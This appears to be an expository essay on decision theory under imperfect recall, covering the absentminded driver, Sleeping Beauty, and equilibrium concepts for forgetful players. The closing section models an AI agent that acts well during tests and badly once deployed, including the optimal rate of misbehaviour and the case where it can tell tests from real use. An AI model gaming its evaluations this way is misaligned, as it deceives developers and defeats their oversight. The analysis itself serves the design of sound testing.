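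The coefficient $4 - 6q$ is also the slope of $V$ at $q$. A small change to the plan affects the driver's payoff at each exit in proportion to how often he gets there, and his beliefs at an exit use the same proportions. So checking that he has no reason to change his present choice is the same as checking that no small adjustment would improve the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that every ex ante optimal plan passes this test. They say this part of their original analysis owes much to discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson.

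The test can also approve a bad plan, as when an agent that forgets its first move settles on the worse of two matching pairs of moves. Aumann and colleagues accept this, and say that the driver has to coordinate his choices before he sets out. The assumption that a deviation affects only the present node also defines a CDT equilibrium, whereas an EDT equilibrium assumes that the agent deviates every time it reaches the information set.

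The driver's indifference gives the plan only limited support, because at the exit he has no positive reason to continue with probability 2/3 instead of 0 or 1. His reason for 2/3 comes from the bar, where he was choosing a rule for both exits. If he can't randomise, neither plan passes the test, because a driver who plans to continue wants to exit and one who plans to exit wants to continue.

### How likely is it that this is the first exit?

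The figure of 0.6 comes from counting visits. The probability of being at a node is the share of all visits to the information set that are visits to that node:

$$P(h \mid I) = \frac{P(h)}{\sum_{h' \in I} P(h')},$$

where $P(h)$ is the reach probability of node $h$. This looks like Bayes' rule, but with absentmindedness the denominator can exceed 1. For the driver it is 5/3, the average number of exits he comes to on a trip.

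Piccione and Rubinstein also consider an alternative that divides each complete path's original probability equally among its visits to the information set. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3, all of which is assigned to the first exit. He continues to the second with probability 2/3, which is split equally, giving 1/3 to each exit. He then believes he is at the first exit with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Without absentmindedness, every path visits the set at most once, so the two methods agree.

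Philosophers know this disagreement as the Sleeping Beauty problem, and have written much about it since Adam Elga's 2000 paper. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is? The answer is 1/3 if we count wakings, since one in three follows heads, and 1/2 if we count runs of the experiment. Defenders of 1/2 can point out that she always knew she would wake, so she learned nothing from waking. The same question arises for an AI agent that developers run many times in tests it can't distinguish from real use.

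One argument for counting visits involves a bet. Piccione and Rubinstein use a tree with the same structure as Beauty's. At every visit, somebody offers the agent a bet that wins $1.10 on the path with one visit and loses $1 on the path with two. An agent that counts paths believes each outcome has probability 1/2, so it accepts every time, expecting to gain 5 cents. But on the two-visit path it accepts twice and loses $2, so it loses an average of 45 cents per run. An agent that counts visits would refuse. Piccione and Rubinstein still say they have no firm view on which definition is right.

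The choice matters to the defence of the driver's plan. Suppose he believes he is at the first exit with probability 2/3 and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Continuing now is then worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and exiting is worth 4/3, so he would abandon the plan and continue for certain. The solution in which he controls only the present exit therefore works only if he also counts visits.

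Counting visits also has the odd effect of raising the driver's valuation of the trip from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 at an exit, although he was certain to reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein quote Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, who observe that at an exit he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip, though he would have considered it fair in the bar.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, explain this with a passenger who makes no driving decisions. The car leaves at each exit with probability 1/2, so it reaches the end of the highway with probability 1/4. At an exit, the passenger thinks he is at the first with probability 2/3, and so the car will reach the end with probability

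$$\tfrac23 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13.$$

For a passenger at the start of the highway, a $30 ticket that pays $100 at the end is a bad purchase, with an average loss of $5. At an exit it looks like a good purchase, and it is one if he buys a ticket at every exit. With probability 1/2 he buys one ticket and loses $30, with probability 1/4 he buys two and loses $60, and with probability 1/4 he buys two and gains $140, for an average gain of $5. The ticket is a poor purchase at the first exit and an excellent one at the second, but he can't choose to buy it at only one of them. He can work this out before leaving, so he has no reason to change his plan along the way.

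A similar shift can occur without absentmindedness. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to be on any of three routes. The first passes only a red sign, the second passes only a blue sign, and the third passes the red sign and then the blue one, by which time the passenger has forgotten the red one. The passenger gives the third route probability 1/3 at the start and 1/2 on seeing either sign. Aumann and colleagues give an example with the same probabilities, in which the rise from 1/3 to 1/2 is certain in advance.

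An agent can keep its estimate of the trip's value constant by counting paths, as Grove and Halpern also showed, but its beliefs about its own choices then conflict with its plan. Under the driver's optimal plan, he is at the first exit with probability 2/3, and half of that probability comes from the path on which he leaves there. If he were told that he was at the first exit, he would have to believe that his randomizing device was about to choose "exit" with probability 1/2, although it is built to do so with probability 1/3.

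### Redrawing the tree

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the paradox comes from a poorly formulated model, and that decision problems can and should be formulated so that no path meets an information set more than once. In his version, the driver becomes two agents with the same payoffs. Chance chooses with equal probability which agent acts at the first exit, and neither is told the result. Each agent has its own information set, which any path meets at most once, and takes the other's behaviour as given.

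In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each agent continues with probability 2/3, just as the driver planned to. But there is also an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get home if the agent that continues is first, and end up in the disastrous area otherwise. Their average payoff is 2, while the original driver can't average more than 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the new game describes neither the physical situation nor any way a driver would plausibly think about it.

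The additional equilibrium is useful for people or programs that are separate. Two copies of a program could earn 2 by agreeing that one exits and the other continues if they have different labels, but they can earn at most 4/3 if nothing distinguishes them. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Gilboa's model in a 2002 experiment by pairing people to play the driver together. When the pairs played repeatedly, they learned to coordinate on the asymmetric equilibrium.

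### When can a plan change?

The other replies keep the tree unchanged and concern what an agent can change when it reconsiders. This question also arises without absentmindedness, as in this example, simplified and recast from *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997). A coding agent discovers which of two equally likely faults a program has. It can apply a workaround worth 2, or hand over to a later session, in which it no longer knows the fault and has to choose between two patches. Patch A is worth 5 against fault A, patch B is worth 6 against fault B, and the wrong patch is worth 0.

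The best plan is to use the workaround for fault A, hand over for fault B, and have the later session apply patch B. This plan is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. But when the agent finds fault A, it would prefer to hand over and have the later session apply patch A, which is worth 5 instead of 2. The best plan is therefore not time consistent by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition.

Battigalli finds this hard to make sense of, because the later session sees only that it has received the job. Under the original plan, it receives the job only when the fault is B, so it will apply patch B and the deviation will earn 0. He therefore proposes constrained time consistency. An agent that reconsiders may change its present action and its behaviour at information sets the original plan would never reach, but it must expect to follow the plan at the information sets the plan would reach. With perfect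 recall, this is equivalent to ordinary time consistency. In general, every optimal plan satisfies it, but so do some inferior plans, such as handing over only for fault A and applying patch A, which is worth 3.5.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that this suits a team whose members can't communicate, but they point out that an agent may be able to pass on an order even when it can't pass on the information behind it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to order it to fire. Similarly, the first session might be unable to save its diagnosis but able to leave the instruction "apply patch A". If so, the later session can distinguish the two cases, and the tree should have two information sets for it instead of one.

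Halpern (1997) raises a similar concern in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*. Information sets don't specify whether an agent knows which strategy it is using. If it knows and can switch strategies, its strategy carries information. For example, a session that finds itself following a revised plan can infer what prompted the revision. Halpern therefore proposes a richer model that explicitly represents what the agent knows about its strategy. Halpern and Pass's later paper, *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, avoids the problem by having players choose their strategies before the game starts and commit to them.

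Halpern also considers a rule under which the driver reconsiders only on his first visit to an information set. The driver can then be certain that he is at the first exit whenever he reconsiders, so the calculation is the same as in the bar and he keeps to 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein see little reason to accept this. Perhaps a driver who wants to change his plan can infer that he hasn't had the chance to change it before. But a driver who reconsiders and keeps his plan might have done the same at the first exit, so he can't rule out being at the second.

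Piccione and Rubinstein describe Barton Lipman's contribution to the debate as including the case of a driver who assumes that the strategy he picks now will also govern every later exit. This assumption again leads him to exit with probability 5/9. They agree with Lipman that there is no one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. They think Aumann and colleagues also rely on an unexplained assumption, because a driver who changes his action now has some reason to expect that he will act the same way when identical circumstances recur. Piccione and Rubinstein also think the paradox is strongest when the driver can't randomise, since nothing guarantees that a rational agent has a random device.

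To sharpen the conflict, they imagine that a program computes the driver's strategy at each exit. He can type Y to carry it out, or N to replace the program with one that continues with a fixed probability $p^*$ at this exit and any later one. If the program is rational, it seems he should always type Y. But if it recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and he believes he typed Y at any earlier exit, then by the formula $1.6 + 1.2p^* - 1.8p^{*2}$, N is better for every $p^*$ between 0 and 2/3. Only the program that exits with probability 5/9 never gives him a reason to replace it.

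This test really changes the problem, however, because the option to replace the program is a new action and provides a kind of memory. Suppose $p^* = 1/3$. The driver can plan to type N half the time and, whenever he types Y, to continue for certain. If he types N at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 1. If he types Y, he reaches the second exit, where N is worth 3 and Y is worth 1. The plan is worth

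$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 1\right) = 1.5,$$

which is more than any plan in the original tree. An agent that can rewrite its own later instructions should therefore have that ability in its tree, and should choose its best plan there. An agent that can't rewrite them has no use for a calculation that assumes it can.

A designer therefore has a fairly simple answer, which is to commit the agent to the plan that earns the most over many trips, continuing with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They doubt that an agent that reasons afresh at each exit, maximising its expected payoff, will arrive at that plan without a further assumption about what it controls. Even assuming that it controls only its present action isn't always enough. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*,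 Board constructs an example in which the best plan fails the test of Aumann and colleagues. The player in it has overlapping information sets, like a driver who recognises the first exit when he is there but at the second can't tell which one it is.

### What people do

In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) tested whether people change their plans as the paradox predicts. In the planning stage, 144 students in Jena saw 56 road maps, made from 14 sets of payoffs, each shown in four background colours. For each map, they filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from the same urn at both exits.

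In the action stage, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and the students filled a new urn each time. The number of similar maps made it hard to remember whether they had seen one before. In half the sessions, the first urn applied to the first exit and the second urn to the second exit. In the other half, the computer decided at random which urn applied to which exit, so even a student who recognised a map couldn't tell which exit the choice was for. Recognising it would still have helped, because a student could raise the average payoff by choosing "continue" once and "exit" once. Half of the students under each procedure also had to guess which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

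Ten of the 14 sets of payoffs were like the driver's, with the best outcome at the second exit. For all ten, under all four procedures, the students' average probability of continuing was lower in the action stage than in the planning stage. Thirty-seven of these 40 differences were statistically significant at the 10% level. The probability of continuing fell to 69% of its planned level when the students had to rely on memory and to 85% when the computer assigned the exits at random.

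One set of payoffs was the driver's own multiplied by ten. For it, the average probabilities of continuing were:

| Procedure | Planned | At an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, with guesses | 78% | 44% |
| Memory, no guesses | 77% | 53% |
| Random assignment, with guesses | 74% | 69% |
| Random assignment, no guesses | 80% | 76% |

The best plan is to continue with probability 67%, but a driver who had made that plan and could reset his whole strategy would choose 33%. The students' choices shifted in the direction of the paradox, but with random assignment they shifted by only a few percentage points. The 44% figure matches the time-consistent value, 4/9, but nothing in the other three figures suggests that this is more than a coincidence.

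The shift could have other causes. Everyone completed the planning stage first, so some of it could come from fatigue or a change of approach over a two-hour session. When the students relied on memory, they also knew that later maps were more likely to be repeats, which gave them a good reason to exit more often as the session went on. Levati and colleagues found that they did. When random assignment removed that reason, a smaller gap remained.

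The students' guesses suggest that many weren't calculating as the paradox supposes. Exits were assigned at random, so students could guess theirs no better than chance, yet those who guessed "second exit" continued less often. With the driver's payoffs, they chose a 59% chance of continuing on average, versus 75% for those who guessed "first exit". Levati and colleagues conclude that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were.

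Results from a control map support the same conclusion. The map paid 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 for driving past both, so the best plan was always to exit, and resetting the strategy at an exit would not have changed that. The students gave continuing an average probability of 2% in the planning stage but 23% at the exits, which makes sense only for someone who thinks he has already missed the first exit.

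## What is an equilibrium when players forget?

A lone agent that forgets still has a best plan, even if it struggles to justify that plan while following it. But a game between a forgetful player and an opponent may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Nash's existence theorem applies to mixed strategies. When players have perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem implies that every mixed equilibrium has an equivalent behavioural one, but a forgetful player can't always reproduce a mixed strategy with a behavioural one.

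### A shoot-out with no equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this in *Imperfect-Recall Games* with the forgetful penalty shoot-out, adapted from a 2008 example by Philipp Wichardt. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets her choice, and picks again before the kick. She gets 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise, and the goalkeeper gets the opposite.

```
Shooter, set W
├─ left ──── Shooter, set K
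│    ├─ left ──── Keeper, set G
│    │    ├─ jump left ──── −1
│    │    └─ jump right ─── 3
│    └─ right ─── −1
└─ right ─── Shooter, set K
     ├─ left ──── −1
     └─ right ─── Keeper, set G
          ├─ jump left ──── 3
          └─ jump right ─── −1
```

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the shooter picks left at her first and second decisions, and $t$ the probability that the keeper jumps left. The chance of a goal is

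$$xy(1-t) + (1-x)(1-y)t.$$

If $t$ is below 1/2, her only best reply is left both times, but then the keeper should always jump left. If $t$ is above 1/2, the same argument applies with left and right swapped. If $t$ is exactly 1/2, she does best with "left, left" or "right, right", because any randomising risks a mismatch. But the keeper should then stop randomising and always jump to the side she picks. So no value of $t$ gives an equilibrium.

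It therefore matters which player reveals their strategy first. A keeper who knows $x$ and $y$ can hold the chance of a goal to the smaller of $xy$ and $(1-x)(1-y)$, which is never more than 1/4. The most the shooter can guarantee herself, her max-min value, is therefore 0. If the shooter knows $t$ instead, the keeper's best choice is $t = 1/2$. She then scores half the time, so the min-max value is 1. With perfect recall the two values of a zero-sum game are equal, but here the gap between them is 1. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when this gap is zero. They also show that under any pair of strategies at least one player could gain half the gap or more. The shoot-out therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, and under any pair of them at least one player could gain 0.5 or more.

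Mixed strategies restore the equilibrium. The shooter decides both picks with one coin toss before play, though she would have to remember the result. The keeper jumps each way half the time, and the game is worth 1 to the shooter.

The shooter forgets only her own action. Some two-player games with only this kind of forgetting, including the shoot-out, have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such games to have one.

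Absentminded players may need more than mixed strategies. The absentminded driver can get an expected payoff of at most 1 with a mixed strategy, but 4/3 with his best behavioural strategy. Halpern and Pass therefore use mixtures of behavioural strategies, in which a player randomly chooses a behavioural strategy before play and then randomises as it prescribes.

### Multiselves equilibrium

One response is to use a weaker definition of equilibrium. A player at one information set can't control what she does at the others, so she might take those choices as given, as she does her opponent's. In a multiselves equilibrium, the choice at every information set is best on that assumption. Kuhn had already described a corresponding game, the agent form, in which a separate agent with the player's payoffs acts at each of her information sets. If no player is absentminded, Nash's theorem applied to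 the agent form implies that a multiselves equilibrium exists.

In one multiselves equilibrium of the shoot-out, the shooter tosses a fair coin for each of her two decisions and the keeper tosses one for the jump. The shooter can't gain by changing one decision, because she scores a quarter of the time whichever side she picks, but changing both together could raise her expected payoff from 0 to 1. In a worse equilibrium, she chooses left at both decisions and the keeper always jumps left. She never scores, but changing one decision wouldn't help, because mismatched decisions don't score either.

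Even a lone agent can get stuck this way. Tewolde and colleagues use a coordination tree that fits two sessions of a coding agent. The first session writes data in an old or a new format, and the second has to read it without knowing which. The payoff is 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if the formats differ. Both matching pairs are multiselves equilibria.

If we replace the 2 with a larger number $\lambda$, the old format remains an equilibrium, so a multiselves equilibrium can be worse than the best plan by an arbitrarily large factor. But this equilibrium becomes more fragile as $\lambda$ grows, because a session prefers the old format only if the probability it gives to the other session using the new one is below $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is under 0.1% when $\lambda$ is 1,000.

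### One visit or every visit

If an agent can return to an information set without knowing it, it needs an assumption about what it does on its other visits to that set, in addition to taking its choices at other information sets as given.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by what it is evidence for. What an agent does now is good evidence of what it does on identical occasions, so the theory assumes that a deviation happens at every visit. Let $\mu_{I \to \alpha}$ be the strategies that result when the player at $I$ switches to the action probabilities $\alpha$ there and nothing else changes. The strategies $\mu$ form an EDT equilibrium if

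$$U_i(\mu) \ge U_i(\mu_{I \to \alpha})$$

for every player $i$, each of that player's information sets $I$, and every $\alpha$.

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it brings about. Since the present choice doesn't cause the choices at other visits, the deviation happens only once. Let $ha$ be the node that follows action $a$ at node $h$, and let

$$D_i(a \mid I) = \sum_{h \in I} P(h \mid \mu)\, U_i(\mu \mid ha).$$

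This adds up the value of taking $a$ at each node of $I$ and then returning to the original strategy, weighted by how likely play is to reach that node. The value of deviating to $\alpha$ is

$$U_i^{\mathrm{CDT}}(\alpha \mid \mu, I) = U_i(\mu) + \sum_a \big(\alpha(a) - \mu(a \mid I)\big) D_i(a \mid I),$$

and $\mu$ is a CDT equilibrium if no $\alpha$ at any information set makes this larger than $U_i(\mu)$.

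$D_i(a \mid I)$ is also the partial derivative of the player's expected utility with respect to the probability of $a$. The CDT value is therefore a linear estimate, which can be far off for large changes in that probability. Suppose a driver passes ten identical exits, each worth 1, and gets 0 if he takes none of them. If he plans to keep driving, the value of exiting under the formula is 10, the sum of a gain of 1 at every exit he would have passed. Exiting is the better choice, but he gains only 1 because he can take only one exit.

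Tewolde and colleagues distinguish the two concepts with an example in which a driver's home is at the third of three identical exits. Reaching home is worth 6 and any other outcome is worth 0. If he continues with probability $c$ at each exit, his expected utility is $6c^2(1-c)$.

Suppose he plans always to exit. Under CDT he has no reason to change, because he must be at the first exit, and if he continues once he will leave at the second, which is also worth 0. Under EDT he considers changing what he does at every exit, and continuing with probability $c = 1/2$ would be worth 0.75. "Always exit" is therefore a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium. The derivative of his expected utility is $6c(2-3c)$, which is zero at $c = 0$ and $c = 2/3$. The best plan is $c = 2/3$, which is worth 8/9 and is an equilibrium under both theories. For the original driver with two exits, "always exit"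 is not a CDT equilibrium, because a single change is enough to get him home.

### How the concepts are related

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, because a player who can't gain from any change of strategy can't gain by changing what she does at one information set.

Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium. Suppose the CDT value of some $\alpha$ exceeded $U_i(\mu)$ by $g > 0$. The player could then move a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from her current probabilities to $\alpha$ at every visit. Her expected utility would rise by $\varepsilon g$, up to terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ this is a gain, so $\mu$ couldn't have been an EDT equilibrium.

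Neither inclusion holds in reverse, because the old file format passes the EDT test without being the best plan, and "always exit" passes the CDT test but not the EDT test.

Without absentmindedness, EDT and CDT equilibria coincide. No path passes through the same information set twice, so expected utility is linear in the action probabilities at any one information set, and the straight-line estimate is exact. If each player has only one information set, EDT and Nash equilibria coincide, because what a player does there is their whole strategy.

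A lone agent always has an equilibrium of both kinds, because its best plan is one. With several players, only CDT equilibria always exist, as Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove. Tewolde and colleagues give a more direct argument. At each information set, compute the advantage $g(a)$ of each action, which is its CDT value minus $U_i(\mu)$. Then shift probability towards the actions with a positive advantage:

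$$\mu'(a \mid I) = \frac{\mu(a \mid I) + \max\{0, g(a)\}}{1 + \sum_{a'} \max\{0, g(a')\}}.$$

This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some strategies unchanged. The advantages average to zero under the current probabilities, so at least one action in use has an advantage of zero or less. The rule doesn't increase that action's numerator, so its probability can stay the same only if the denominator is 1. Then no action has a positive advantage, which is the condition for a CDT equilibrium.

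Lambert and colleagues' proof generalises Gilboa's idea of splitting the driver into two agents. They require agents who share an information set to use the same probabilities, which rules out the asymmetric equilibrium in Gilboa's version.

### The driver and the policeman

Lambert and colleagues also provide a game without an EDT equilibrium. A policeman is chasing an absentminded driver. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her. He waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and he always catches her at the second exit because it has a camera.

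```
Driver, set D
├─ exit ─────── Policeman, set S
│    ├─ wait at first exit ── caught
│    └─ wait at the end ───── escapes
└─ continue ─── Driver, set D
     ├─ exit ─────── caught
     └─ continue ─── Policeman, set S
          ├─ wait at first exit ── escapes
          └─ wait at the end ───── caught
```

If the driver continues with probability $p$ and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability $q$, she escapes with probability

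$$p^2 q + (1-p)(1-q).$$

This curves upwards as a function of $p$, so the best $p$ is always 0 or 1. But if she always exits or always continues, he knows where to wait, and she should then do the opposite. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, and since each player has one information set, it has no EDT equilibrium either. Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply because it requires every mixture of two best replies to be a best reply too. At $q = 1/2$, always exiting and always continuing are both best replies, but every strategy in between is worse.

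(Tewolde and colleagues find the same in a version of the shoot-out where the shooter can't tell her two decisions apart. It has an EDT equilibrium only if a saved shot to the left is worth at least as much to her as a goal.)

The policeman game does have a CDT equilibrium, at $p \approx 0.62$ and $q \approx 0.45$. If the driver forms her beliefs by counting visits, she believes she is at the first exit with probability 0.62, and exiting this once is as good for her as continuing this once. The policeman is also indifferent, because the driver is as likely to leave at the first exit as to reach the end.

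Given the policeman's 45%, however, 0.62 is the driver's worst choice of $p$. She escapes 38% of the time, while always exiting would raise this to 55%. The CDT test finds points where the slope of her escape probability is zero, and here that point is its minimum. But 0.62 is her safest choice if the policeman can learn $p$ before deciding where to wait, because she escapes 38% of the time wherever he waits. For someone programming a forgetful agent that opponents can study in advance, this guarantee is a better reason to choose 0.62 than its being part of a CDT equilibrium.

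### Judging a change before play or at the moment of choice

The definitions above measure a deviation by its effect on expected utility before play begins. Piccione and Rubinstein, like the economist Robert Strotz earlier, instead consider what the player would gain from her present position onwards. Philosophers call this perspective *de se*.

To compare the two, Tewolde and colleagues restore the coordinating agent's memory. In the file example, the second session then sees which format the first one used. Suppose the first session uses the old format with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, and the second plans to use the new format whatever it sees. If the second session sees the old format, it loses 1 by keeping to that plan. The expected loss before play is only $\varepsilon$, because the second session sees the old format with probability $\varepsilon$.

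They argue that the present-moment view may suit people, who care about their current selves, but that an AI agent or a team should care about the effect on the whole run. They also object that an agent judging from the present moment needs beliefs about where it is, and the formula for those beliefs divides by zero at any information set its strategy never reaches.

The two views agree about which CDT deviations are worthwhile at any information set that play reaches. If the agent counts visits, the gain it calculates from the present moment is the gain calculated before play divided by the expected number of visits. That number is positive, so dividing by it doesn't change the sign of the gain.

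They differ at information sets that play never reaches, and when an approximate equilibrium is good enough. Suppose a designer accepts a strategy if no single change would raise its expected payoff, calculated before play, by more than 0.01. In a situation that arises once in a thousand runs, the strategy could then make a mistake that loses up to 10. When the worst mistakes are in rare situations, the designer should check the loss in each situation as well as the average.

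### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

An absentminded agent that judges from the present moment also needs a rule for forming its beliefs. It can count visits, which Tewolde and colleagues call generalised thirding, or count complete paths, which they call generalised double halving. They build on work by Briggs (2010) and by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) on which of these rules fits which decision theory. The best plan remains an equilibrium if the agent combines CDT with counting visits, or EDT with counting paths.

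The original driver, whose best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, shows what goes wrong with the other pairings. The table gives the probability of continuing that he would choose at an exit, having set out with that plan:

| | Counts visits | Counts paths |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2/3 is as good as any other | 1 |
| EDT | about 0.53 | 2/3 |

With EDT and path counting, his beliefs about how the trip will end are the same at an exit as in the bar. A rule for both exits therefore has the same expected payoff as it did in the bar, $4p - 3p^2$, and he again chooses $p = 2/3$. In general, the agent's choice at an information set can't affect whether it reaches that set at all, so learning that it has arrived doesn't change how it ranks its options.

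With EDT and visit counting, he maximises

$$\frac{(4p - 3p^2) + p(4 - 3p)}{1+p} = \frac{8p - 6p^2}{1+p}.$$

This counts a trip twice if it reaches both exits, so it averages over exits when he should average over trips. It peaks when he continues with a probability of about 0.53, which is worth 1.28 per trip, compared with 4/3 for his plan.

This double counting also exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Sleeping Beauty, for example, wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Before the experiment, she accepts a bet that wins $2.60 on heads and loses $2.50 on tails. At every waking, she can take another bet that loses $3 on heads and wins $1 on tails. If she counts wakings, she gives heads a probability of 1/3. If she also follows EDT, she assumes that accepting now means accepting at every waking, so she would win $2 on tails.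 She expects to gain 1/3 × (−3) + 2/3 × 2, or about 33 cents, and accepts. Across all the bets, she loses 40 cents on heads and 50 cents on tails. With either of the matching pairs, she would refuse the second bet.

Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, discusses attempts to settle the Sleeping Beauty dispute with this kind of test, by working out what each belief would lead Beauty to do and whether that is reasonable. Such a test can prove only a limited amount about beliefs alone, because each belief is paired with a decision theory and a bad bet may result from the decision theory. A matching pair also doesn't guarantee a good plan, since the driver with three exits can follow CDT, count visits, and still exit every time.

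### Threats when players forget

A forgetful player may also face a threat that nobody would carry out. In a longer version of the policeman game, the driver first decides whether to surrender, which gives both players 0, or speed up. If she speeds up, the policeman can ram her car, which gives each of them −1, or let the chase begin. In one Nash equilibrium, she surrenders because his strategy is to ram her car if she speeds up.

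With perfect recall, sequential equilibrium would exclude this threat and leave another solution. Here there is no sequential equilibrium, because the chase has no Nash equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues solve this with a multiselves sequential equilibrium. Like the ordinary version, it is the limit of strategies that give every action a positive probability. But it requires only that a player's gain from changing her action at a single visit shrinks to zero as the strategies converge. In this game the driver speeds up, the policeman doesn't ram her, and both then play the CDT equilibrium of the chase. The policeman expects to lose 0.38 if he lets the chase begin, compared with 1 if he rams her.

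Lambert and colleagues define four equilibrium concepts for games with imperfect recall, which correspond to the equilibrium of the agent form, Nash equilibrium, sequential equilibrium and trembling-hand perfection. The first is the same as the CDT equilibrium. All four exist in every finite game, each stricter one implies the weaker ones, and with perfect recall they reduce to the standard concepts. The existence proofs assume that players form beliefs by counting visits, and Lambert and colleagues leave open whether the equilibria always exist under other beliefs.

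Stricter versions of equilibrium don't rule out bad coordination. The equilibrium in which the shooter never scores satisfies even the multiselves form of trembling-hand perfection. If all three choices go wrong with the same small probability, a goal is equally unlikely whichever side she picks at either decision, so she has no reason to change. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are less relevant when a player has more control over her later actions.

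Halpern and Pass assume instead that players choose whole strategies before the game and commit to them. Each player's strategy must also remain optimal off the path of play, but only compared with alternatives that respect her information sets.

The coding agent adapted from Battigalli (1997) shows the difference. It either applies a workaround, worth 2, or hands over to a session that doesn't know the fault. Patch A is worth 5 against fault A, and patch B is worth 6 against fault B. With both faults equally likely, the agent's best plan is to hand over only for fault B and apply patch B, which is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. On finding fault A, the agent would like to hand over and have the later session apply patch A. Halpern and Pass don't allow that switch, because the later session would then have to apply different patches in situations it can't tell apart, so the best plan passes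 their test. The inferior plan of handing over only for fault A and applying patch A is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. It fails their test because the agent could have chosen better at the start, but it passes all of Lambert and colleagues' tests because no single change improves it.

The right approach for an AI system depends on what its parts can share. If somebody chooses one program for the whole run, it makes sense to compare complete plans. Halpern and Pass's mixtures also assume that the program can draw a random number at the start and still use it at the end. If separate teams write the parts and can't coordinate, the system may well end up in a poor multiselves equilibrium.

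An agent that commits to a plan has to remember which plan it chose. Halpern and Pass point out that an agent with perfect recall could instead work out its plan again at each step, but that a forgetful agent can't do this safely if two plans are equally good. Suppose both patches are instead worth 3 against the right fault and −6 against the wrong one, while the workaround is still worth 2. Handing over only for fault A and handing over only for fault B are now both worth 2.5. A later session that doesn't know which plan it is following has to guess between the patches, which is worth −1.5 on average. A cautious agent might then use the workaround every time and get only 2. Storing the plan in the agent's code or instructions avoids this problem.

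Halpern and Pass also consider agents that may reconsider their strategies at each information set. With perfect recall, this leads to the same equilibria as committing in advance, but with imperfect recall it may not. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) study players whose utility falls when they use more computation, and who may therefore rationally choose to forget. They show that, under natural assumptions, reconsidering and committing in advance again lead to the same equilibria for these players.

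## How does an agent act when it cannot tell a test from real use?

Developers usually run an AI agent on simulated tasks before they let it do real ones. The results are a guide to real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. An agent that wants to do something its developer would forbid has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. Whether it can do so depends on whether its information sets separate tests from real use.

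Suppose the developer runs one test and deploys the agent only if it acts well. The agent gets a payoff of 1 for acting badly in real use and 0 otherwise. The real task looks exactly like the test, and the agent can't remember whether it has already been tested.

```
Test (Agent, set T)
├─ bad ──── 0 (not deployed)
└─ good ─── Real use (Agent, set T)
     ├─ bad ──── 1
     └─ good ─── 0
```

This is the absentminded driver problem with different payoffs. The agent does best by acting well at the first node and badly at the second, but it must use the same rule at both because it cannot tell them apart. If it acts well with probability $x$, its expected payoff is $x(1-x)$, which is highest at $x = 1/2$.

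If the agent has to pass $n$ tests instead of one, the payoff and its derivative are

$$U(x) = x^n(1-x), \qquad U'(x) = x^{n-1}\big(n - (n+1)x\big),$$

so the best plan is to act well with probability $n/(n+1)$.

| Tests | Acts well | Passes every test | Passes, then acts badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 37.0% | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 36.8% | 0.037% |

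The agent becomes more careful as the number of tests grows, so its chance of passing barely changes and never falls below $1/e$, or about 37%. Adding tests still helps the developer because an agent that passes misbehaves less in real use.

If the agent can tell the test from real use, the two nodes belong to different information sets. It then acts well in every test and badly in use, and gets a payoff of 1 regardless of the number of tests. Passing a test is therefore no evidence of how it will act in use. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) compare this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They note that tests can still establish a minimum level of ability, because an agent must have any skill it displays, though it may be hiding others.

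### The coding assistant

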